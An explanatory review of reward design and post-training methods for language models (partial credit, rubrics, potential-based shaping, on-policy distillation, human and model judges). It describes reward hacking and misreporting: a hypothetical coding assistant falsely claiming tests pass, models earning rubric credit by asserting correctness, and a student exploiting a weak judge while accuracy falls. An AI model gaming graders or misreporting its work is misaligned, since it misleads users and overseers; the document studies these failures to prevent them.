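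The best evidence for useful spillover comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). They adapted a 2010 computer game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a programming language for it that no model could have seen in training. On one family of these puzzles, Qwen3-4B had no success in 128 tries. Training with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. Rewarding the share of tests that a program passed led to some progress for about 100 steps, but training then stalled with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct.

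The researchers succeeded by starting with partial credit and then switching to pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct, and then the model abruptly learned to solve almost all of the puzzles. Rewarding near-misses had made the model able to succeed occasionally, and the stricter reward built on those successes. An animal trainer does something similar by raising the criterion for a reward, though usually in more than one step.

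Partial credit was much less useful on ordinary programming problems. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with pass-or-fail reward on three models, keeping the rest of the training identical. In the main comparison, the model trained with partial credit improved faster at first, but by the end it solved 40.9% of test problems on a single try, and the pass-or-fail model solved 40.6%. With 16 tries per problem, the partial-credit model solved 55.6% and the pass-or-fail model 57.6%. Switching from partial credit to pass-or-fail a third of the way through training made no clear difference.

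The two studies probably got different results because their models started at different levels. The model in Li and colleagues' main comparison ended up solving about three-quarters of its training problems at least once under either reward, so its pass-or-fail groups contained plenty of successes, while the puzzle model's had none. Partial credit seems most useful for producing the first successes, which a model that almost never behaves well also needs.

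Li and colleagues also found that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. A crude program that tries every possibility may pass most tests yet need a complete rewrite, while a nearly correct program with one small error may fail most of them. Rewarding the crude program moves the model away from the solution. Within a group, the updates from several partly correct programs also tended to point in different directions and cancel out.

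A better measure of closeness may give better results. In *FLARE* (2026), partial credit from a model trained to judge coding agents beat pass-or-fail reward on all four benchmarks, with the same starting model and number of attempts. For problems with a known answer, Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing two failed attempts and preferring the one whose reasoning makes the correct answer more probable under the current model. This definition of a near-miss is attractive because it ties closeness to what the model would do next. A developer could apply it to the coding assistant by measuring how likely the full report becomes after each attempt's reasoning.

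### The bicycle that rode in circles

A bonus for progress can also teach the learner to keep collecting the bonus without ever reaching the goal. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and steer it to a goal. They rewarded it for driving toward the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The rider circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to the result quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It collected the bonus on one half of each circle and lost nothing on the other half.

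Klassen's slides reduce the problem to a row of four places that ends at a goal. Each move between places earns −1, and the move to the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for each move along the row toward the goal. One step forward and one step back now earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1, so an agent that goes back and forth forever earns more than one that finishes.

The repair is to require that the bonuses around any loop sum to zero. If two routes from the start to a place s have total bonuses a and b, and a route back to the start has total bonus c, then a + c = 0 and b + c = 0, so a = b. Every route from the start to s must therefore have the same total bonus, which depends only on s. This total is called the potential of s, written Φ(s). A move from s to s′ must then add Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

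In Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), the general form of the added reward is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discount factor γ is a number up to 1 that makes a reward count for less with each step of delay. Over a path s₀, s₁, s₂, s₃, the discounted total of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

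Each potential in the middle of the sum appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the first and last potentials remain. A loop starts and ends in the same state, so without discounting its sum is Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₀) = 0.

Suppose the four places in the row have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has a potential of 9. A step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back now brings an extra penalty of 3.

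| Route | Original reward | Bonus for forward moves only | Potential differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One step forward and back, then to the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |

The one-sided bonus makes the detour worth 1 more than the direct route. With potential differences, the detour is worth 2 less, as it was originally.

Ng and colleagues proved that an added reward of this form never changes which policy is best. If Φ is 0 at the end of every task, the added reward lowers the value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change. They also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some task, unless the designer knows more about how the task works.

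The guarantee covers only the policy that is best under the reward, and a learner may take a long time to find it. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, studied learners that estimate the future reward of each action. He proved that adding potential differences to the reward has the same effect on their behaviour as adding Φ(s) to their initial estimates. A good potential therefore speeds up learning, as better initial estimates would. If the initial estimates are too low, the time the learner takes to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

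A potential-based bonus also can't separate eight failed attempts in GRPO if each complete rollout gets one score and Φ is 0 once the response is finished. The added rewards for any rollout then sum to −Φ(s₀). All the attempts in a group begin from the same prompt, so this sum is the same for each, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. The bonus could still guide a method that scores individual steps.

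### Grading a vague report

A score of 0.4 for a vague hint rewards a finished answer, so it lacks Ng and colleagues' guarantee and can change which policy is best. Suppose that when the coding assistant tries to write a full report, it names the right tests only 30% of the time, scoring 1, and otherwise scores 0. Trying then averages 0.3, which is better than hinting under the strict judge, where a hint scores 0, but worse under the graded judge, where a hint always scores 0.4. To avoid this, the credit for a hint would have to be less than the chance of writing a successful full report, and that chance is lowest at the start of training, when partial credit is most useful.

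Developers usually grade open-ended answers with a rubric, a checklist that a judge model applies. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula. Each criterion i has a weight wᵢ and a score sᵢ of 0 or 1, and the reward is the sum of the wᵢsᵢ divided by the sum of the positive weights, limited to between 0 and 1. An answer can therefore make up for failing an essential criterion by meeting several easy ones.

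A rubric for the coding assistant might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Polished but vague message | "Two tests still fail." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says plainly that tests failed | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Names the failing tests | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains the change to the code | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Lists the edited files | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Suggests a next step | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Is courteous | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Reward** | | **0.5** | **0.3** |

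The vague message scores higher, although only the blunt one tells the user not to merge the code. Raising the first weight would help in this case. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also considers grouping criteria so that an answer gets credit only if it meets all of them. A developer could use such a group to give credit for courtesy and next steps only if the message also admits that the tests failed.

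Judges also give credit for words that only resemble the required content. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls this "Vacuous Credit" and describes judges that give high scores to empty assurances, generic safety advice and defensive qualifications when the required content is entirely missing. For example, a judge could count the defensive qualification "Some edge cases may need another look" as an admission of failure, and reward the assistant for candour even though it hasn't told the user what failed.

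*OPD Before RL* (2026) found that models learned to earn credit by claiming that their answers were correct or met the rubric. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, all eight answers received full marks in 41.2% of groups. With no difference in score within those groups, the zero-advantage problem returned at the top of the scale. To regrade these answers, the researchers had the judge quote the passage that met each criterion, and they withdrew the credit if there was no such passage or it was only a heading. The same rule would work well for the coding assistant, because a vague hint contains no test name to quote.

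A more accurate judge does not solve the problem if the rubric leaves things out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model beat its starting version when strong judges used the rubric, but lost to it when judges of the same class compared the answers without one. The rubric rewarded completeness more directly than it penalised padding, factual errors and irrelevance. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that training with rubric rewards first raised and then lowered quality on tasks unlike those in training. Its remedy is to score a random selection of the criteria each time, so the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list.

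Researchers have also begun to use rubrics for conduct. *RUBAS* (2026) applies one to the safety of AI agents. It adds a penalty of 0.6 when the final response contains no reasoning, because a model could otherwise satisfy the safety criteria by leaving its reasoning out, and it gives an unfinished attempt a flat −0.5. Each penalty blocks one shortcut that the designers foresaw. The obvious shortcut for the coding assistant is to sound worried about everything, so a rubric would have to penalise false alarms on passing tests as well as silence about failing ones.

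## What changes when a model learns from its own attempts instead of demonstrations?

A demonstration shows what an expert does in the situations that experts get into. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the coding assistant on sessions in which an engineer always runs the tests before commenting on the fix. The assistant later writes "That should fix it" before running the tests, and then two of them fail. None of the examples shows it how to retract the claim, because the engineer never had to.

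*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) studies programs that learn by copying an expert, for example to steer a car in a racing game. If such a program picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over a task of T steps when it acts alone.

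The square appears because one mistake can lead to more. Take a learner that errs with probability ε at each step until its first mistake, after which it is in unfamiliar territory and gets every later step wrong. The chance that step t goes wrong is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, or roughly tε when ε is small. Adding this up over the whole task gives about

ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2.

With ε at 1%, the learner makes an average of 0.53 mistakes in a 10-step task and 1.97 in a 20-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes. A learner that recovered immediately from every mistake would average 0.1 and 0.2 mistakes, respectively.

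Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), trains a first policy on the expert's demonstrations and then lets it act. The expert labels each situation the learner got into with the right action. The learner then trains on these labels together with all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. The best resulting policy's total penalty on the task exceeds the expert's by at most about uTε, a bound that grows in proportion to the task's length, T. Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy across all the situations collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

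This guarantee needs an expert who can answer questions about any situation the learner reaches, and a learning method whose average error approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. The proof gets the second property by assuming a strongly convex loss, which has only one lowest point, but large neural networks don't have such a loss. Finally, mistakes have to be recoverable, because otherwise u can be as large as T and the bound grows with T² again. For example, an assistant can correct an overclaim in its next sentence, but it can't restore a database after deleting the only copy.

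DAgger isn't shaping, because the learner's attempts only determine the situations, and the expert still supplies the answers. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, separates these two choices for language models, where a "state" is the prompt plus the text so far:

| Method | Who writes the text so far | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | An outside source | The example's next token, at every position |
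| Reinforcement learning | The current model | A reward, often one score per attempt |
| DAgger | The learner | The expert's action at every step |
| On-policy distillation | The current model | A teacher model's guidance along the attempt |

### Forgetting and distance from the original model

Much of the recent evidence about on-policy training concerns forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities while a model learns a new task. Developers want to teach the coding assistant candour without making it worse at coding, and to teach it a new programming language without making it stop refusing harmful requests.

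Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use. They ran SFT and GRPO with dozens of settings each and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between the new task and six older abilities. GRPO improved on the new task with almost no loss of older abilities. SFT, which used correct answers from other models for the mathematics and science tasks, lost older abilities as it improved on the new task, most steeply when that task was mathematics.

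They explain the difference by how far training moves the model, measured by KL divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same outputs,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)].

KL(p‖q) is zero if p and q are identical and grows as p puts more probability on outputs that are rare under q. It usually differs from KL(q‖p).

Many policies can solve a task perfectly and still be at different distances from the original model π₀. Suppose the coding assistant's 1% of full reports is made up of 0.8% plain sentences and 0.2% bulleted incident reports, and the judge accepts both. For any policy q that writes only full reports,

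KL(q‖π₀) = KL(q‖π₀ restricted to full reports) − log 0.01.

The last term contributes 4.6 for any q. The first term is zero only if q keeps the original four-to-one mix of styles. If SFT uses only incident reports as demonstrations, q puts all its weight on that style and the total rises to 6.2. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that an idealised form of reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail reward finds the policy closest to the original model among all those that always pass, because it reweights what the model already writes. Real networks don't meet the proof's conditions, so the result explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee it.

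To test this further, the researchers trained a small network to sort handwritten digits into even and odd, accepting any even digit as a correct label for an even image. They then measured how much the network had forgotten about how to classify clothes. The divergence between the original and trained networks on the digits, KL(π₀‖π), explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method was used, compared with 71% for language models. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on correct labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original network caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that demonstrations do not have to cause forgetting if they resemble what the model would have written.

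Unlike SFT, GRPO also lowers the probability of bad attempts, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether this was what protected old abilities. They found that the protection came from using the model's own attempts. A method that learned only from the model's own correct answers retained about as much as GRPO, while one that learned from other models' good and bad answers forgot about as much as SFT.

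### Fresh and stale attempts

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their SFT examples were correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points:

| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
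| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

The abilities that could suffer included refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Removing GRPO's penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Models trained with an older reinforcement learning method that lacks GRPO's advantage estimate learned less but also forgot little.

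Chen and colleagues also tested how recent the attempts have to be, by fine-tuning models on correct answers they had written before training began. This caused severe forgetting. A 1-billion-parameter Llama learning general knowledge lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when it learned from the larger model's answers. When the model instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the problems, it matched or beat SFT on the new task with mild forgetting or none. So a developer whose reviewers take days to grade closing messages can probably use slightly outdated attempts, but shouldn't rely on one batch from the start of training.

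*On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in October 2025, gives a more extreme case. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered answers made it worse at following instructions, although those answers should have taught it nothing new. The company suggests that each batch differs slightly, by chance, from the model's true distribution, so the first update shifts the model a little. From then on, the model is learning from answers produced by an earlier version of itself.

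Distance from the original model predicts forgetting less well than the digit experiment implied. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. For the small Llama, the stale answers produced less divergence than the larger model's answers but more forgetting. *OPDArena* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on five pretrained models and found that changes in the model's outputs outside the new task tracked forgetting more consistently than changes within it. This is a problem for a law that relies on measurements from the new task alone.

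### How much of this is the learning rate?

The case for on-policy training weakened considerably in autumn 2026. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) suspected that researchers had made SFT look bad through their choice of learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. They re-ran Chen and colleagues' worst case of forgetting, in which Llama 3.1 8B learned general knowledge. With different settings, SFT matched GRPO on the new task and lost essentially nothing elsewhere. On a tool-use task from a later study by Shenfeld's group, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced SFT's score on the new skill by about 1 point but preserved more than 9 points on old skills.

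On-policy training kept some advantage over SFT. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with a method in which a copy of the model that can see the demonstration guides the model's own attempts. This method worked across a wider range of learning rates. On US bar exam questions, it also gained 26.7 points with a loss of 5.4, while well-tuned SFT gained 23.3 with a loss of 9.9.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) ran the cleanest test in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. They trained a small student model to match a larger teacher's probabilities for every next token, and varied only which model wrote the text. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. At the lower learning rate, scores on old abilities changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11 to 14 points, whichever model wrote the text. The students had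 at most 1.5 billion parameters, and their answers were mostly short, which left little room for errors to build up in the way that worried Ross and colleagues.

This criticism applies less to *RL's Razor*, which compared the best results from many learning rates. Still, a developer who sees SFT destroying old skills should lower the learning rate before trying on-policy training.

The theoretical argument that reinforcement learning limits forgetting has a similar weakness. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes a model as a mixture that shows its old behaviour with weight β and a new one with weight 1 − β. If the two don't overlap and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses only new examples, the loss contains the term log[1/(1 − β)], which is smallest at β = 0, so training removes the old behaviour completely. Reinforcement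 learning keeps the old behaviour in this analysis, but its target already includes a share of it. SFT also keeps the old behaviour if a fraction λ of its examples show it, in which case β settles at λ. Some of the protection therefore comes from including old behaviour in the target, which a developer can do without on-policy training.

### A teacher that grades every word

Thinking Machines Lab compares reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach and finding out only who won. Supervised fine-tuning is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is meant to work like a coach who grades each of the beginner's own moves.

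The student model writes a rollout. A stronger teacher model then reads it and computes how probable it would have made each token, given the same preceding text. The advantage of token yₜ is

Aₜ = log π_teacher(yₜ | …) − log π_student(yₜ | …).

Suppose the student, a coding assistant, has written "I changed the parser, and" and continues with "all", on its way to claiming that all tests pass. If the student gave "all" a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is log(0.05/0.9), or −2.9. If the student had instead continued with "two", which it gave 0.02 and the teacher gives 0.6, the advantage would have been +3.4. On average, the negative of this advantage equals KL(student‖teacher), so training brings the student closer to the teacher in the situations the student itself creates.

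On-policy distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the Qwen3 team, whose model scored 67.6% on a mathematics competition after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. On-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. The company also used the method to recover some of what a model had forgotten during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal documents and chat raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36%, but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher then raised the scores to 41% and 83%.

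However, the teacher can fail to penalise an error that follows from an earlier one. In one of the company's examples, a student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalises the words that begin the wrong reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from everything before it. A false "all tests pass" could go unpenalised for the same reason if an earlier sentence had made it predictable.

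Nie tested whether a student also picks up its teacher's faults. He damaged a small Qwen model with harsh SFT and then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original, by continuing the student's own partial answers:

| Model | Grade-school mathematics | Truthfulness | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.8% | 30.0% | 43.6% |
| Damaged teacher | 42.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Its student | 46.6% | 27.5% | 43.0% |

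Nie emphasises that the student beat its teacher on all three tests. But the student also started out better on all three, and it ended below its starting point on two. So on-policy training passed on only part of the damage, which is a much weaker result than learning well from a bad teacher. When the teacher supplied only next-token probabilities instead of short continuations, the student's mathematics score fell to 4%.

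A stronger teacher can also fail to help. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, gave the same 1.5-billion-parameter student two teachers of similar ability. One was the student's size but had gone through further reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap with it. The other was a slightly better 7-billion-parameter model, and the student learned nothing from it. The researchers conclude that a teacher must reason in a way compatible with the student's and have capabilities that the student's earlier training didn't cover.

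Their other experiment bears on DAgger's assumption that mistakes are recoverable. They cut off long student attempts at various points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy advantage was 37 percentage points after 1,000 tokens of the student's text but only 2 points after 16,000, although some attempts may have been nearly over by then. If the teacher can't rescue an attempt, its feedback on the next word is probably of little use, so on-policy distillation may be least reliable in the long tasks where compounding errors matter most.

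### What a model never writes for itself

Staying close to the original model is an advantage only if the original behaved well, and the coding assistant already had a habit of making a false claim. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting once the new behaviour was far enough from anything the model already did.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that reinforcement learning amplifies every valid strategy the original model has, while SFT reinforces only the strategies in its demonstrations. This result favours reinforcement learning when the model already has a good strategy and SFT when it doesn't. The case for SFT is clearest with facts, because no number of attempts would have taught Qwen3-8B what was in Thinking Machines Lab's internal documents.

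Even a teacher that grades every token may be unable to introduce something new. Suppose the next word should be the name of a failing test, to which the student gives a probability of 0.0001 and the teacher 0.5, with the rest on one alternative. Piskorz and colleagues derive how strongly each direction of KL pushes up the student's score for that word:

| What training minimises | Push on the word's score | In this example |
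|---|---|---|
| KL(teacher‖student) | p_teacher − p_student | 0.4999 |
| KL(student‖teacher) | p_student × [log(p_teacher/p_student) + KL] | 0.0009 |

The second row shows the direction that Thinking Machines Lab uses. Its push is more than 500 times weaker because it is multiplied by the student's own tiny probability. In Piskorz and colleagues' experiments, this direction also produced a narrower range of answers. Among students that did equally well on a single try, those trained this way solved fewer problems in ten tries.

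Demonstrations also pass on unwanted habits. Piskorz and colleagues told a teacher model to reason in Spanish and trained student models to solve problems from it. Nearly all the students switched to Spanish, but the student trained on its own text with KL(student‖teacher) still answered mostly in English. The insensitivity that makes this combination poor at introducing new behaviour also kept the student from learning an unwanted habit. Someone who trains an assistant to be honest using another model's messages might want this effect, since those messages also carry the other model's tone and evasions.

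How well the demonstrations fit the student also matters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, demonstrations from a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model. The Qwen student even beat the reinforcement learning models on a hard science test outside its training. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) leaves SFT unchanged and alters the demonstrations to be closer to what the student would write.

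Combining demonstrations with the student's own attempts works better when the student starts too far from the behaviour it has to learn. Li, Zuo and colleagues first fine-tuned a student on 200,000 of its teacher's answers and then switched to on-policy distillation. This student consistently outperformed one that used on-policy distillation from the start. Piskorz and colleagues found that students that had learned from their own text did 10–15% better on harder arithmetic puzzles than students that had learned from the teacher's. But after 300 further steps of reinforcement learning, the students that had started with the teacher's text did best, even though they had solved almost none of the harder puzzles at first.

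For the coding assistant, the choice between demonstrations and feedback depends on how often it already writes a full report. If it does so in only one message in 10,000, a developer would do well to start with a modest set of demonstrations at a low learning rate, mixed with ordinary coding work to preserve its existing skills. Some demonstrations should start from the assistant's own premature "That should fix it" and show how to retract it. Once full reports appear regularly in the assistant's rollouts, feedback on those rollouts can replace the demonstrations.

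## Does it matter who gives the feedback?

Once a developer replaces demonstrations with feedback, a person, another model or the coding assistant itself has to judge the assistant's closing messages. Any of these judges will sometimes misjudge a near-miss. Scattered mistakes do little harm, but if a judge consistently makes the same mistake, training can turn it into a habit in the assistant.

### Praise for improvement

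People praise the same action more when the learner had been behaving badly before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a forbidden patch. The trainers rated every step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward). For two rounds the dog crossed the patch, took a needlessly long way around it, or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the long way around. Trainers rated its first step +9.8 on average if the dog had been crossing the patch, −18.3 if it had been going the long way, and −10.8 if it had been taking the best route.

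MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that a person's rating is closer to an advantage than to a reward. They define the advantage of an action a in situation s as

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q is the total reward the learner can expect after that action and V is what it can expect on average from its current behaviour. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the rating f directly as the advantage. It changes the policy's weights by α f ∇log π(a|s), where α is the learning rate, so any positive rating makes the action more likely.

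Suppose a reviewer values a false claim at 0, a vague hint at 0.4 and a full report at 1, and rates each message by its value minus the assistant's current average. Early in training, 90% of messages are false claims, 9% are vague hints and 1% are full reports. Later, the shares are 10%, 30% and 60%.

| Message | Early rating (average value 0.046) | Later rating (average value 0.72) |
|---|---|---|
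| False claim | −0.05 | −0.72 |
| Vague hint | +0.35 | −0.32 |
| Full report | +0.95 | +0.28 |

As under GRPO, the hint's rating turns negative once better messages are common. Praise for the full report also shrinks as it becomes routine.

Shrinking praise can undo learning if the algorithm treats praise as a measure of the action's worth, as the older method TAMER does. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a wheeled robot. They gave it many rewards in quick succession for staying still when it saw a ball, and they trained it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When the robot was shown both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it drove forward. The single reward was weaker than the earlier burst, so it pulled the estimated value of staying still below that of driving. Under COACH, the same reward would have made the robot more likely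 to stay still.

A developer could repeat TAMER's mistake by pooling ratings from different stages of training. With 100 messages from each stage in the table, the average rating is −0.11 for a false claim and −0.16 for a vague hint. Most of the false claims come from the early stage, when the reviewer expected little, and most of the hints come from the later one. A reward model trained on the pool would therefore learn to score the false claim higher, although the reviewer never preferred it. Asking reviewers which of two messages is better avoids this problem, because they judge both with the same expectations.

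Real ratings only roughly match the advantage. If a dog always takes the same step, that step has an advantage of zero, but the trainers gave it −18.3, apparently because they were punishing a lack of progress. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a later variant of COACH converges when the feedback equals the advantage exactly, a condition most reviewers could not meet.

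### Praise that leads in circles

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, studied what happens when a learner tries to collect as much praise as possible. Their participants trained virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without stepping into the garden. In one experiment, 39 people rated 24 single steps, each by a different dog. Under the ratings of 36 participants, a dog could earn a net reward by walking in at least one loop. One such loop, up the path and back through the garden, would earn an average of +1.20 per lap, on a scale where the best rating for a single step was +1.

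This is the same problem as the bicycle that rode in circles, but here it comes from the way people ordinarily praise. Ho and colleagues argue that people use a reward to communicate that a step was right and expect the learner to work out the rest. To test this, they built some learners that maximised total reward and others that treated each rating as evidence about what the teacher wanted. In three versions of the experiment, 540 people each trained one learner. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but the reward-maximisers kept collecting praise outside the house, and people could reliably teach only the other kind to go in.

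Their teachers did not cut the praise in response. The better an algorithm was at maximising reward, the harder it generally was to train. In a separate experiment, 41 people trained a dog programmed to improve and then behave perfectly for seven days. Their praise for the intermediate steps declined but was still +0.43 at the end, whereas the advantage of a step the dog always takes would be zero. People reduce praise for routine behaviour, but too slowly to protect a learner that maximises praise.

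A long coding session, unlike a single closing message, lets an assistant repeat a behavior that gets praise. If a reviewer praises the assistant each time it finds and corrects a mistake in its own code, and training adds up the praise, the assistant can increase its total by making extra mistakes to correct. Applying each rating only to the action it follows would remove that incentive, but it would not help if the ratings themselves were misleading. Sixteen of the 39 participants, for example, tended to praise any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction.

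People can often learn from feedback despite such flaws. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the same disapproval. GRPO uses only the numerical reward, whereas a written comment can explain what was wrong.

### A model that marks its own attempt

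Language models can read such comments, and a method called SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization) trains on what they do with them. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, describe the following steps:

1. The model attempts a problem without help.
2. The training program collects feedback, such as an error message, a failed test or a successful attempt from the same group.
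3. The program adds this feedback to the prompt and computes how probable the same model now finds each token of the original attempt. The model doesn't write a new answer.
4. An update moves the model without the feedback toward the probabilities of the model with it.

For a token yₜ in an attempt at problem x with feedback f, the advantage is

Aₜ = log π(yₜ | x, f, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

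This is on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a better-informed copy of the student rather than a stronger model. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and it included n. The feedback was "Don't include n." When the model re-scored its attempt with this feedback, it lowered the probability of the few tokens that set the end of the range and left most of the others nearly unchanged. GRPO would have given every token in the attempt the same advantage.

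Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 competition programming problems and then tested it on four measures of other abilities:

| Model | Programming | Average score on other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9% | 43.5 |
| SFT on answers written with the feedback | 42.7% | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2% | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8% | 42.4 |

SDPO reached GRPO's final programming score with a quarter as many attempts. It still beat GRPO when the researchers averaged its advantages into one number per attempt, so part of the gain came from the content of the feedback rather than from word-by-word scoring. The evidence that SDPO causes less forgetting is much weaker. SDPO lost 1.1 points on other abilities and GRPO lost 1.7, but a different learning rate might close that gap.

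The method also works without written feedback if one of the attempts in the group succeeds and can be shown to the model. Across science questions and tool use, SDPO scored 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, although GRPO did better on some tasks. On very hard programming problems, where GRPO would learn nothing until the first success, SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to have the same chance of finding a solution.

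Self-judgement works only if the model can recognise its mistake when it sees the feedback. SDPO did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Even Qwen3-8B tended to stick to its first answer when the prompt included its failed attempt. Its new answers then led to the same test output 30% of the time, compared with 10% without the attempt, and training this way ended at 44.5% accuracy instead of 48.3%. The self-teacher also needs limits on how it changes during training. When it changed freely along with the student, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged, while a self-teacher frozen at its starting point took the student to 48.8%.

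SDPO resembles the correction procedure used in animal training, in which a rat that chooses the wrong door sees which door the food was behind and immediately repeats the trial. Both tie the correction to the exact mistake, but in ordinary SDPO training the model re-scores its old answer and moves on without having to produce a better one. The version for very hard problems is closer to the animal procedure, because the model tries the same problem again after each update. Even then, the model may have seen only an error message, not the right answer as the rat has.

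Error messages help with programming, but they may not make a model more candid. The coding assistant had already seen the two failed tests when it wrote "all tests pass", so showing it the test log again may change little. It needs a comment such as "This message hides two failures", and another model would probably have to write such comments at the scale of model training.

### Mistakes that a judge shares

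A judge model without an answer key can assess only how convincing an answer looks to it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics with such judges. These are the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter student over 150 steps, on problems outside its training set:

| Source of reward | Answers the judge accepted | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
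| 1.5-billion-parameter judge | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Answer key | – | 61% → 65% |

Feedback from the largest judge kept the student from getting worse but did not improve it. In one answer the judge accepted, every step was right except the last, where the student added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The judge rewarded this near-miss as a success, so the student got no signal to correct the sum.

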